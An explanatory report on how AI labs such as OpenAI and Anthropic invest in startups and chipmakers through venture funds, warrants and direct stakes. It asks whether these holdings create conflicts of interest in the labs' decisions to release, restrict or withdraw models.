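# Corporate venture capital at AI labs and conflicts of interest in safety decisions

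## What is a venture arm, and what is a safety decision?

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also invest in other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all hold stakes in startups, some of which build their products on the investing lab's models. The success of those startups depends partly on which models the lab sells and on what terms. The lab also decides whether a new model is safe enough to sell. Holding back a model could therefore lower the value of companies the lab partly owns.

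It is hard to establish whether a lab's venture investments have ever changed a safety decision. Scholars have studied corporate investment in startups for decades and the governance of AI labs more recently, but little direct evidence connects the two. Much of the case on both sides relies on evidence from other industries or on argument alone.

### How a venture fund works

A young company with few assets and years of losses ahead can seldom borrow what it needs from a bank, so it sells part of itself to investors. Venture capital is money invested in startups this way, mostly through funds. *Private Funds*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a fund pools money from several investors, and an adviser with broad discretion invests it for them.

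Most funds are partnerships with two classes of member. Limited partners supply the money but do not run the fund. The general partner, an individual or a firm, makes the final investment decisions and is legally responsible for the fund, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *Catching Disruption* (Fan 2018), a legal study of corporate investors, reports that the general partner usually contributes 1 percent of the capital and the limited partners 99 percent, yet the limited partners have no right to approve individual investments. The partnership usually lasts seven to ten years, and the partners then liquidate it.

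The managers collect an annual fee, typically 2 to 2.5 percent of the capital that investors have committed, and keep a share of any profit, called carried interest. The law firm Cooley, in a primer on corporate funds, gives the classic share as 20 percent. Suppose a fund invests $100 million and later sells its holdings for $300 million. Leaving fees aside, the investors first get their $100 million back. Of the $200 million profit, $40 million goes to the managers as carried interest and $160 million goes to the investors. The managers gain much more from a big success than they lose from a failure. If the holdings had sold for only $50 million, the managers would have received no carried interest, but as holders of 1 percent of the capital they would have lost only $500,000.

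A startup in which a fund holds a stake is called a portfolio company. The fund usually invests in rounds, so it can stop if the startup misses its targets, and it often takes a seat on the startup's board. How much control this gives the fund varies, and a minority investor can have a lot of money at stake without being able to decide what the startup does. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts the sale of FairX, a futures exchange, to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The venture firm Hyde Park held about 15 percent of FairX and had appointed one of its three directors. That director opposed the sale, but the other two outvoted him.

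Investors who want to back one particular company sometimes set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that pools money, usually for a single investment. In 2024 the venture firm Menlo Ventures used one to gather $750 million from many small investors to buy more of Anthropic, according to *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

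### What changes when the investor is a company

In corporate venture capital, an operating company buys minority stakes in startups for strategic benefit as well as profit. The unit or fund that makes these investments is the company's venture arm. Besides shares, the company gets what NIST (2008), the US standards agency, called "a window on new technologies".

A corporate venture arm usually invests its parent's money. When a corporation announces a "$500 million fund", it often means an internal budget with no separate legal entity behind it, according to Cooley's primer. In a 2018 survey by the trade publication Global Corporate Venturing, 77 percent of corporate investors said they invested from the corporate balance sheet, and 23 percent had a separate structure with general and limited partners. Even a separate fund may be largely a formality, because the corporation can be the only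 limited partner and own the general partner too. In that case, Cooley says, the rules that matter are in the investment committee's charter, which sets what the fund may buy and who must step aside when there is a conflict of interest.

A company can also hold a direct stake, meaning shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) that the company itself owns, outside any fund. Balance-sheet investing produces direct stakes, even if the company calls it something else in a press release.

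Their aims also differ. Of the companies in the 2018 survey, 55 percent mixed financial and strategic goals, 35 percent focused mainly on strategic ones and 10 percent put financial returns first. Alphabet's arm GV, which told the same publication in 2019 that it sought only financial returns, was an outlier. Strategic goals vary, and Fan separates them using a classification from the business scholar Henry Chesbrough. When a lab backs startups that use its models, the best fit is what Chesbrough calls an enabling investment. A company making this kind of investment funds the suppliers, customers and outside developers around its product because their growth raises demand for the product. Intel's venture arm is the standard example.

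A corporate investor, unlike an ordinary venture firm, has a parent company whose strategic aims affect its decisions. Fan argues that a corporate investor may keep funding a startup that has missed its milestones because the parent wants the technology, or drop one that is doing well because its success no longer helps the parent. The financial value of an AI lab's stake in a startup may therefore understate the lab's interest in it, since the startup could also be a customer and an advertisement for the lab's model.

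*Organizational Structure and Decision-Making in Corporate Venture Capital* (Strebulaev and Wang, 2021) is the fullest study of how corporate venture units decide. It draws on interviews with senior staff at 74 units, 78 percent of those active among S&P 500 companies, and finds that the parent company's executives play a pivotal role in approving individual investments. *Corporate Venture Capital* (Strebulaev, 2022), a set of slides on the same research, adds that about a quarter of the units report to the chief executive and only 19 percent pay carried interest. *A Peek Inside the Hidden, Messy World of Corporate Venture Capital* (Rinker, 2022) puts the latter figure at 15 percent. By either figure, most people who run these units have no direct share in the profits, which go mainly to the parent. However, the companies studied were large and publicly listed, and did not include OpenAI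 or Anthropic.

Outside investors in a corporate fund, such as Microsoft in OpenAI's first one, complicate matters. According to Cooley's *Structuring CVC-Backed Funds* (2026), a corporation that owns part of the general partner takes on legal duties to all the limited partners. It may then have duties to investors who want the portfolio to grow and have no particular stake in how carefully the parent tests its products. Cooley's standard remedies are recusal, which means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict, and information barriers, which are rules that keep confidential information in one part of a firm from reaching another. Cooley concedes that commercially sensitive information can still reach the parent.

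### The decisions that turn on safety

A safety decision is a decision about a model that turns on the risk of harm. A lab faces five main ones:

- whether to train a more capable model, or to continue training one that shows dangerous abilities;
- whether to release a finished model, and to whom, since a lab can use it internally or offer it to selected partners before the public gets it;
- whether to restrict a model, for instance by blocking some uses or limiting who may buy access;
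- whether to withdraw a model that customers already use;
- whether to pause work altogether until the lab understands a problem better.

AI labs are making these choices now. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving models to select partners first and slowing some releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company stopped development.

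Labs have written down some of the rules they apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sorts a model's abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons into tiers. OpenAI then assesses how much risk remains with its safeguards in place, and if that risk is above an acceptable level, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

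This process leaves plenty of room for judgment. Tests can suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, but they don't settle the question, and the framework calls the final determination a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI says it has sometimes used that latitude cautiously, treating a model as above the threshold because it could not rule that out. It could also use that latitude to treat a model as below the threshold, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether a close call reflected the evidence or something else.

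In general, technical staff test the model, a safety group advises, senior executives make the safety decision, and the board of directors oversees them. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee supervises. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so these details may change.

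Executives therefore make the main decision about models, and at most large companies with venture units they also help choose the investments. At a lab that followed this pattern, the same few people could approve a stake in a startup and later decide whether to restrict the model the startup relies on.

### Conflicts of interest and the duties of directors

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a decision-maker's other interest could sway a judgment owed to someone else, whether or not it does. An executive who owns shares in a medical startup built on a model that now looks unsafe has a conflict as soon as the question of withdrawing the model comes up, and still has one after deciding to withdraw it. The executive acts on the conflict only by letting the shares change the decision.

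Ownership records can show that someone has a conflict of interest, but not that the person acted on it. To show that, an investigator needs some idea of what the person would have decided without the shares. A decision that benefits the person financially proves little, since it may also have been the right one. This is why rules on conflicts usually apply before anyone has done anything wrong.

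The law already covers part of the problem. Directors and officers owe their corporation a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests, and those of its shareholders, ahead of their own. In Delaware, where most US startups incorporate, the duty also requires the board to set up a system to monitor employees for illegal activity, but not to monitor business risks (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). A dangerous but lawful release would seem to count as a business risk.

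Loyalty to the company is a much better standard for judging conflicts of interest when the executive holds the stake than when the company does. An executive who keeps a model on the market to protect their own shares puts personal gain ahead of the company. If the company owns the shares, their value is part of the company's interest, so protecting it looks like loyalty.

Several AI labs are public benefit corporations, which complicates this. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This duty does not dictate the outcome. A valuable portfolio increases the financial interests that directors must weigh against the risk to the public.

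### Who owns what

Discussions of money and AI labs tend to run together three different relations of ownership.

At least 95 outside investors, including the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a PitchBook tally that The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2026. Some bought their shares second-hand from employees or earlier investors, so fewer than 95 may have negotiated with both labs. An earlier count by Wired, which NDTV reported, found roughly 90 shared investors, or almost 42 percent of OpenAI's backers.

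Venture firms used to regard backing direct competitors as a conflict of interest, because an investor who helps guide one company may learn things useful to its rival. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) calls the practice "once taboo". When Sound Ventures, already an investor in OpenAI, wanted to back Anthropic as well, it asked both chief executives for permission. The labs' need for capital has since weakened the norm, as has uncertainty about which lab will win. Fan and Nguyen give this uncertainty as the reason some investors back several labs. An investor in both labs has less at stake in which one wins, but may still want both to sell as much as possible.

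In corporate venture capital at AI labs, a lab invests in another company rather than receiving investment itself. A single stake can be both kinds of investment. Google owns part of Anthropic, which makes it an outside investor in an AI lab. But Google also trains models, so the same stake is an AI lab's investment in another company.

Executives and directors also invest their own money. A chief executive's private shares in a startup are not corporate venture capital, but they can create a conflict even if the lab has no stake in the startup. Personal and corporate investments overlap when insiders invest through the company's own fund. Cooley's primer describes funds in which the chief executive, other senior executives and sometimes board members invest personally alongside the corporation, partly so that they will follow the fund more closely. If a lab set up its fund this way, withdrawing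 a model could cost money to both the lab and the person making the decision.

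## How does OpenAI invest in other companies?

Two venture funds bearing OpenAI's name buy stakes in startups. OpenAI has also obtained the right to acquire shares in AMD and Cerebras, two chipmakers that supply its computing power. The funds look more like ordinary corporate venture capital, but the rights to the chipmakers' shares could be worth many times more.

### The first fund held none of OpenAI's money

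The OpenAI Startup Fund began in 2021 with a plan to invest $100 million and ended up with $175 million. According to its website, its investors include "Microsoft and other OpenAI partners" but not OpenAI itself. The University of Michigan's endowment also invested in the fund, according to Fortune (2023), which drew on public filings. The endowment had also invested directly in OpenAI and in a separate venture fund run by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

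Fan and Nguyen point out that companies typically fund their own venture arms. Outside investors funded OpenAI's, while OpenAI supplied its name and some of its staff. OpenAI had no capital at risk, but it could gain a growing customer for its models if a startup did well. Its interest in these companies was therefore mostly strategic, since the investors' share of any profit went to the outside investors.

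Fan and Nguyen think the outside money made conflicts of interest worse. They argue that commercial pressure from Microsoft and the other investors could influence what the fund bought, at the expense of safety, in sensitive fields such as healthcare and law. They argue from the fund's structure rather than from any particular investment. Limited partners normally have no say over individual investments, so Microsoft's influence would have had to come from its wider relationship with OpenAI as its largest investor.

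The people choosing the OpenAI Startup Fund's investments came from OpenAI. In 2022 the fund described its management team as including members of OpenAI's leadership and technical staff. Sam Altman held legal control until 2024, when Ian Hathaway took over. Hathaway had co-managed the fund since 2021 and led its accelerator program, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*.

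By 2023 the fund had reported gross assets of about $325 million. That figure is partly an estimate, because shares in a private startup have no market price and funds usually value them at the price the last buyers paid. OpenAI could share in any gain only if it had a claim on the carried interest, which is the managers' share of the fund's profits.

The fund later raised more money through special purpose vehicles. F4 Fund, in an online profile, counts five, which had raised a total of $114.2 million by December 2024. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) reports that the first three raised $10 million, $15 million and $5 million in the first half of 2024. A later one raised $44.3 million, which leaves about $40 million for the other.

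A fund of fixed size can run short of money because its startups are doing well. If it owns 10 percent of a startup that then sells new shares amounting to 20 percent of the enlarged company, its holding shrinks to 8 percent unless it buys some of them. A special purpose vehicle lets the managers raise money to buy those shares without reopening the main fund. OpenAI said one of its five vehicles would both support existing portfolio companies and make new investments. Together, the five added almost two thirds to the main fund's original $175 million.

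### The second fund reverses the arrangement

The Information had earlier reported that OpenAI was about to start raising a second fund, far larger than the first, and wanted an experienced venture capitalist to run it. "Raising" suggested that OpenAI would again take money from outside investors. But OpenAI was reportedly the only investor in the $400 million fund that came to light in August 2026, according to Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a directory entry that relays press reports. The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) gives the same size. Both accounts are second-hand, and they are better evidence of the fund's size than of how it works.

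That August, OpenAI was still looking for an experienced investor to lead the new fund. The Information had explained that the search might be hard because partners at established venture firms dislike leaving before their funds pay out, which can take years. Everything Startups still listed Hathaway as a partner in the OpenAI Startup Fund.

Suppose each fund buys a stake for $10 million and later sells it for $50 million, and the managers take 20 percent of the profit.

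In the first fund, Microsoft and the other outside investors supply the $10 million. They get it back along with $32 million of the profit, and the managers take the other $8 million. In the second fund, OpenAI supplies the $10 million and collects $42 million, or possibly the full $50 million, since most large corporate venture units pay no carried interest. If the startup collapses instead, the first fund's outside investors lose $10 million and OpenAI loses nothing. In the second fund, OpenAI, and ultimately its shareholders, would bear the whole loss.

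It is less clear who chooses the investments. Hathaway, the general partner of the first fund, could not turn down a promising startup to please OpenAI without failing the fund's outside investors. When a company is the sole investor in its own fund, it can write the rules as it likes. OpenAI could let an independent manager choose the investments or require its own executives to approve each one. The second would be closer to normal practice at large companies.

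Because the second fund has no outside limited partners, OpenAI has no duties to such investors, but it also owns the whole portfolio. If OpenAI withdraws a model and a startup in that fund loses half its value, OpenAI bears the loss, unlike with the first fund.

OpenAI's reasons for changing course can only be inferred, but the simplest explanation is that it could now afford to. In November 2026 it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The second fund is less than 4 percent of that round.

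### What the first fund bought

F4 Fund counts 44 investments by the OpenAI Startup Fund as of November 2025, ranging from startups' first funding rounds to late ones. Some were probably repeat investments in the same company. The main fund and its five vehicles raised about $289 million, or less than $7 million per investment, so most of the stakes are likely to be small. For example, the fund joined a $243 million round for Ambience Healthcare in July 2025 that was larger than the main fund itself.

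Much of the portfolio is software for office and professional work. Harvey makes AI tools for lawyers, Cursor is a coding tool from the startup Anysphere, and Endex builds AI agents that work in Excel. Ambience sells to healthcare providers. Speak, which teaches languages, and Milo, which helps parents keep track of their children's activities, sell to consumers. The fund has also backed robotics companies, including Figure AI and Physical Intelligence, which makes general-purpose software for robots. Physical Intelligence raised $400 million in 2024 at a valuation of more than $2 billion. A few investments are in security and biology.

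A decision about one of OpenAI's models would affect some of these companies more than others. A startup that sells a legal or coding assistant may rely on a language model for nearly everything its product does, so customers would notice at once if OpenAI withdrew the model. The startup might switch to another lab's model, and its losses would depend on how quickly it could switch. A company developing its own software for robots would be less affected. This is an inference from what the companies sell, not from their contracts with OpenAI.

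Some portfolio companies also compete with OpenAI. Cursor, for example, helps programmers write code, as does OpenAI's own product Codex. When a customer leaves Codex for Cursor, the fund's stake becomes more valuable, but OpenAI may lose a subscription. OpenAI's strategic interest in a portfolio company can therefore conflict with the fund's financial interest.

### What startups get besides cash

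In 2022 the fund offered startups early access to future OpenAI systems, help from its team and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. With early access, a startup can have a product ready on the day a model is released to the public. The credits also benefit Microsoft, which gains as an investor in the fund if the startup grows and as a cloud provider if the startup stays on Azure after the credits run out.

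The Information counted at least 16 companies in the portfolio at the time. It described the investments as part of a larger strategy that could tie "a generation of young companies" to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud.

Converge was the fund's accelerator, a short course for startups, usually offered in return for shares. The first Converge lasted five weeks and gave each participant a $1 million equity investment, workshops and early access to models, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Funding AI Startups with $1 Million Equity Investments*. Ten companies had received investments within about a month of the program's launch. The second, in 2024, had room for 10 to 15 startups over six weeks, again with $1 million each, and included talks by OpenAI researchers, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Startup Fund Announces Second Converge Startup Cohort*. Founders did not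 need previous experience with AI.

OpenAI also told applicants that their products did not have to run on its systems, according to VentureBeat. This weakens but doesn't refute the idea that the fund locks startups in. Founders who are free to choose any model may still build on the one they got first, with help from its developers. Settling the question would require knowing how many portfolio companies depend mainly on OpenAI and how hard it would be for them to switch.

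OpenAI also gives similar help to people whose companies it has no stake in. OpenAI Grove is a five-week program for people who want to build something with AI but don't yet have an idea for a company, and it lets them try new tools and models before general release. OpenAI's *Shape what’s next* says that startups backed by certain venture firms can get credits and dedicated technical support. By November 2026, OpenAI was working with startups from before their first funding until they were large, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI “catalyst” for startups, says European executive, amid startup application layer concerns* (2026).

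These programs make it hard to tell how ownership affects OpenAI's decisions. Even without a venture fund, OpenAI would want startups to build on its models, because they pay to use them. If it released a model early to please startups, it might have done so because it owned stakes in some of them or simply because it expected sales from all of them.

Early access also bears on safety more directly than cash does, because giving an unreleased model to a few outside companies is a small-scale release. If those companies include portfolio companies, OpenAI is choosing early users partly because they are investments, when it might be safer to choose the users best able to spot or contain problems.

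### Shares in return for buying chips

OpenAI has rights to shares in AMD and Cerebras, and it gets these shares largely for being a customer. This differs from how its funds work, because a venture investor pays cash for shares.

The larger deal is with AMD, a publicly traded chipmaker, and dates from October 2025. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million shares at one cent each, almost a tenth of the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. OpenAI cannot use the warrant all at once. The shares vest, meaning that OpenAI earns the right to buy them, in portions called tranches. AMD set out the conditions in a regulatory filing:

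- **Purchases.** The first tranche vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and full vesting requires purchases of six gigawatts. (Large chip orders are often measured by the electricity the chips draw.) Purchases by OpenAI's affiliates and other authorized buyers count too.
- **Share price.** AMD's shares must reach a series of targets, which rise to $600 for the final tranche.
- **Other milestones.** OpenAI must also meet certain technical and commercial conditions before it can use each tranche. OpenAI links these to deploying AMD's chips at scale.

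Buying all 160 million shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million. At $600 each they would be worth $96 billion.

The vesting terms reward OpenAI for buying more computing power. Suppose the shares vested in six equal tranches of about 26.7 million, one for each gigawatt, though the real tranches may differ in size. If OpenAI had bought five gigawatts, AMD's shares stood at $600 and OpenAI had met the other conditions, buying the sixth gigawatt would let it acquire $16 billion worth of shares for about $267,000. OpenAI might well place that order even if five gigawatts were enough for its needs. If AMD's shares were at $400, though, OpenAI would get no shares for the sixth gigawatt until the price rose.

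The warrant resembles a bulk discount in that the chips become cheaper overall as OpenAI buys more. Unlike an ordinary discount, its value depends on AMD's share price, so OpenAI also has a reason to want AMD's shares to rise. That price depends partly on how much computing power investors expect AI companies to buy. OpenAI says the warrant's purpose is "to further align strategic interests".

A lab that paused training or restricted a popular model might need fewer chips for a while, and could then reach the later tranches late or not at all. The terms therefore give OpenAI an incentive to avoid such measures, but nobody has shown that this has influenced a decision there. A pause of a few weeks would probably make little difference to purchases planned over several years. OpenAI could also use the chips to run models it had already released, and purchases by other authorized buyers would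 still count toward the tranches.

OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from the chipmaker Cerebras for more than $20 billion, with an option to expand to two gigawatts by 2030, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. In return, Cerebras issued OpenAI warrants for up to 33.4 million non-voting shares, which would give OpenAI a stake in the company's value but no formal say in running it.

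OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest. Cerebras doesn't have to pay the interest if it repays the loan by delivering computing capacity, so the loan can work as an advance payment. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) reports that the loan agreement alone gave OpenAI access to about a sixth of its potential 10 percent stake. Roughly another sixth vests if Cerebras maintains a value of $40 billion. About a third of the shares therefore don't depend on how much of the $20 billion OpenAI spends. Given the terms Axios reports, only part of the warrants can be contingent on buying two gigawatts, although Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, describes the warrants as contingent on that purchase.

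Cerebras later sold shares to the public at $185 each. At that price, 33.4 million shares would be worth about $6.2 billion, before subtracting whatever OpenAI has to pay for them. The one-sixth of those shares that came with the loan would be worth about $1 billion, roughly the amount OpenAI lent.

Cerebras relies heavily on OpenAI. Their contract is worth about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue, which was about $510 million. If OpenAI cut its orders, it could badly damage a company in which it stands to own a tenth. AMD has other large businesses and could better absorb such a loss.

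### How large these interests are

The $400 million in the second fund is about 0.03 percent of OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the fund's holdings grew tenfold, the gain of $3.6 billion would be about 0.3 percent of that valuation. A gain of that size seems unlikely to persuade OpenAI as a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back, especially when releasing a major model brings in revenue of its own.

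The Cerebras shares, at $185 each, are worth about 0.5 percent of OpenAI's valuation. The AMD shares would be worth nearly 8 percent if OpenAI earned all of them and the price reached $600. Of these holdings, only the AMD warrant might be large enough to affect how fast OpenAI expands, and OpenAI may never earn most of it.

Amounts that are trivial for OpenAI can be very large for one person. If OpenAI hired a venture capitalist to run the second fund on the classic terms, a gain of $3.6 billion would produce $720 million in carried interest. That would matter for safety only if the person receiving it also had a say in what happens to the models.

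## How do Anthropic, Google and Microsoft invest in startups?

Anthropic's best-known startup fund, like OpenAI's first fund, invests other people's money. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that owns part of Anthropic, supplies the money and picks the companies. Anthropic contributes free use of its models and some of its employees' time. It has also bought at least two direct stakes with its own money. Google and Microsoft have more conventional venture arms. Google is also set to own about a seventh of Anthropic.

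### The Anthology Fund

Menlo and Anthropic announced the Anthology Fund in July 2024. The fund was to invest $100 million in early-stage startups, and Anthropic described the money as "financed by Menlo". Menlo invests at least $100,000 in each startup, which also receives $25,000 in credits for Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

By June 2026 the fund had backed more than 60 companies, according to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). If Menlo had invested the full $100 million by then, it would have averaged less than $1.7 million per company. Credits for 60 startups total only $1.5 million at face value.

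The Anthology Fund was modeled on the iFund, a 2008 partnership between Apple and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins to back developers of apps for Apple's mobile devices, according to the caption of a Dailymotion video, *Anthropic and Menlo Ventures Launch $100 Million Anthology Fund*. The caption adds that Anthropic takes no shares in the startups. Like Apple, Anthropic can gain from the startups' growth without owning any of them, and it also gets their feedback on its products. A video caption is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's own account of who finances the fund.

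Any profit therefore goes to Menlo and its investors. Menlo had raised $1.35 billion the previous November, but its press office said the firm was still discussing with its limited partners exactly where the Anthology money would come from (TechCrunch, *Menlo Ventures and Anthropic team up on a $100M AI fund*, 2024).

Menlo also appears to choose the investments. Founders apply online, and Menlo's software scores and ranks the applications. Tim Tully, a Menlo partner, told TechCrunch that the firm would investigate these companies less thoroughly than usual. Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation*, the fund's web page, lists six Menlo partners as the investment team and says they work with Anthropic's leaders "to support" the startups. However, Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes Anthology as a fund "which we co-lead with Anthropic".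 That could mean Anthropic helps choose the companies, or only that it helps run the program. Even without a formal vote, Anthropic could recommend a startup or object to one, and Menlo would have good reason to listen.

The Anthology Fund doesn't require startups to use Claude, according to its FAQ, which adds that Claude was the best language model available and that the best developers would presumably want it. On the same page, Menlo Ventures describes the founders it wants as people "who harness Anthropic's cutting-edge technology". An applicant could reasonably conclude that building on Claude would help their chances. Accepted startups attend quarterly sessions with Anthropic staff "designed to optimize their use of Claude", according to FinTech Futures' *Menlo Ventures and Anthropic Launch $100M Anthology Fund to Accelerate AI Innovation*.

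Twice a year the startups also present their work to Menlo's partners and Anthropic's leaders. The launch materials named Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as one of those leaders. She also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The fund's advertised benefits include Anthropic's models, tools and research, but not early access to unreleased models, which OpenAI's first fund offered.

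Suppose a startup backed by Menlo's Anthology Fund spends $2 million a year on Claude, and Menlo's stake in it is worth $10 million. If Anthropic withdraws the model for safety reasons and the startup fails, Menlo and its investors lose $10 million. Anthropic loses $2 million a year in sales, the same as if any other customer of that size went out of business. The fund may increase the number of companies that depend on Claude, but it doesn't give Anthropic a stake in them.

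The startups are also not permanently tied to Anthropic. Two of the fund's first three exits, meaning sales that let investors cash out, were to companies with links to OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, bought Fintool, which makes software for financial analysis. Cursor, which OpenAI's first fund invested in, bought Graphite, which makes tools for programmers. In May 2026, the networking company Cisco announced that it intended to buy the third startup, Astrix Security.

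### Menlo's far larger stake in Anthropic

Menlo first invested in Anthropic in 2023, before the company had a product or revenue. Menlo led a funding round the following year and has taken part in every round since. Citing Bloomberg, Dina (2026) reports in *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* that Menlo has invested roughly $1 billion and that its stake is worth about $14 billion.

A special purpose vehicle supplied about $500 million of Menlo's $750 million investment in 2024, according to Cryptonomist (2026), which cites Forbes. The other $250 million came from Menlo's own fund and from insiders at the firm. If the $14 billion includes the vehicle's shares, much of the gain will go to the vehicle's investors rather than to Menlo's funds.

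Menlo has much more at stake in Anthropic than in the Anthology startups. A 1 percent rise in Anthropic's value would add $140 million to Menlo's stake, more than the whole Anthology Fund has to invest. If a startup would benefit from switching to a cheaper model from another lab, the switch would help Menlo's investment in the startup but hurt its investment in Anthropic. Because the Anthropic stake is so much larger, Menlo would often do better financially if the startup stayed with Claude. There is no evidence that Menlo has ever pressed a startup to stay, and a single startup's spending would barely affect Anthropic's value.

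The same arithmetic applies to safety decisions. If Anthropic withdrew a dangerous model before it caused a scandal, Menlo might come out ahead even if several Anthology startups failed as a result. If the withdrawal instead slowed Anthropic's growth for years, Menlo would lose on both Anthropic and the startups. Menlo's partners also have a personal interest, since a $13 billion gain would bring them $2.6 billion in carried interest at the traditional 20 percent rate, though Menlo's actual terms may differ.

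Menlo has little formal power over Anthropic. Its $14 billion stake was at most about 1.6 percent of the company, which was valued at more than $900 billion in June 2026. Menlo could urge Anthropic's executives to release a model sooner, but it could not outvote them.

Menlo Ventures says its early relationship with Anthropic gave it "a rare vantage point" on AI models and the businesses forming around them, and that it learns through the Anthology Fund what new startups are building and what they need. Anthropic's leaders see some of this at the demo days, which could help the company spot misuse of its models early and decide which products to build in competition with the startups.

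In June 2026 Menlo raised $3 billion, the most in its 50-year history. One fund will back companies in their first rounds, and the other will back companies that are already growing. Dina argues that Menlo's success with Anthropic persuaded investors to supply the money. If so, Menlo has profited from Anthropic's rise through both its shares in the company and a larger pool of capital to manage. At the usual fee of 2 to 2.5 percent, Menlo would earn $60 million to $75 million a year from the new funds, whether or not their investments succeed.

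### What Anthropic buys with its own money

Anthropic's first direct investment in another company was a stake in Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire had earlier received money from the Anthology Fund.

Anthropic made a larger investment in May 2026, when it and three financial firms, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, founded a company that helps businesses adopt Claude. Blackstone (2026) describes the company as a standalone entity with Anthropic engineers working inside its team. *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each put in around $300 million of a planned $1.5 billion, and Goldman Sachs put in $150 million. If every investor paid the same price per share, Anthropic owns about a fifth of the company.

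This is a clear case of what Chesbrough calls an enabling investment, because the new company exists to create demand for Claude. Its backers can introduce it to hundreds of businesses, many of which they partly own. If Anthropic restricted Claude, the company would find it much harder than an Anthology startup would to switch to another lab's model. If Anthropic withdrew only one version of Claude, the company's engineers might be able to move clients to another version.

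The $300 million at risk is small for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or more than $180 million a day, so Anthropic would lose less than two days' revenue if the new company failed completely. The $300 million is also about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's June valuation, the same share that OpenAI's second fund is of OpenAI's valuation.

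Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) introduced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October. The fund is to hold Anthropic's own shares rather than stakes in startups, so it is not a venture arm. Anthropic plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to the fund, if its stockholders approve, and to use it for giving, such as donations to nonprofits.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google competes with Anthropic and also finances it. In April 2026 it committed $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, with another $30 billion to follow if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Reuters' *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (2026). Two months later Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion. At that valuation, Google's first $10 billion was worth more than $25 billion, ignoring any new shares Anthropic had issued since.

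Google is projected to own 13.7 percent of Anthropic after the public offering, according to S-1 figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). That stake would be worth more than $120 billion at the June valuation. Google's shares generally carry no votes, so it cannot use them to make Anthropic release or withhold a model. Anthropic reserves this class of shares mainly for "strategic business partners", and they generally become voting shares if the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

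The conditions on the remaining $30 billion may give Google more influence than voting rights would. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts attached to the S-1 let Google tie that money to revenue targets. A lab that delays or withdraws a model will usually sell less for a while. If Anthropic were just short of a target, holding back a model could cost it some of Google's investment as well as sales.

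The more Anthropic needs the money, the more this would matter. It has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, but it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Google's $30 billion would buy shares, which Anthropic could offer to other investors instead. So the targets probably add some pressure to keep revenue growing, but Anthropic could afford to miss one.

The stake also changes Google's incentives in decisions about its own models. If Google held back a new version of Gemini, its main model, some customers might switch to Claude. For every $1 billion this added to Anthropic's value, Google's stake would gain $137 million. Holding back a model out of caution would therefore cost Google slightly less than it would cost a lab with no stake in its rivals, although Google would gain nothing from customers who left for OpenAI.

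### The venture arms of Alphabet and Microsoft

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two venture arms that are separate from Google. GV started in 2009 as Google Ventures and invests in fields from software to medicine. CapitalG started in 2013 and invests in larger private companies that are already growing fast. Alphabet funds both, and each has its own team of investors.

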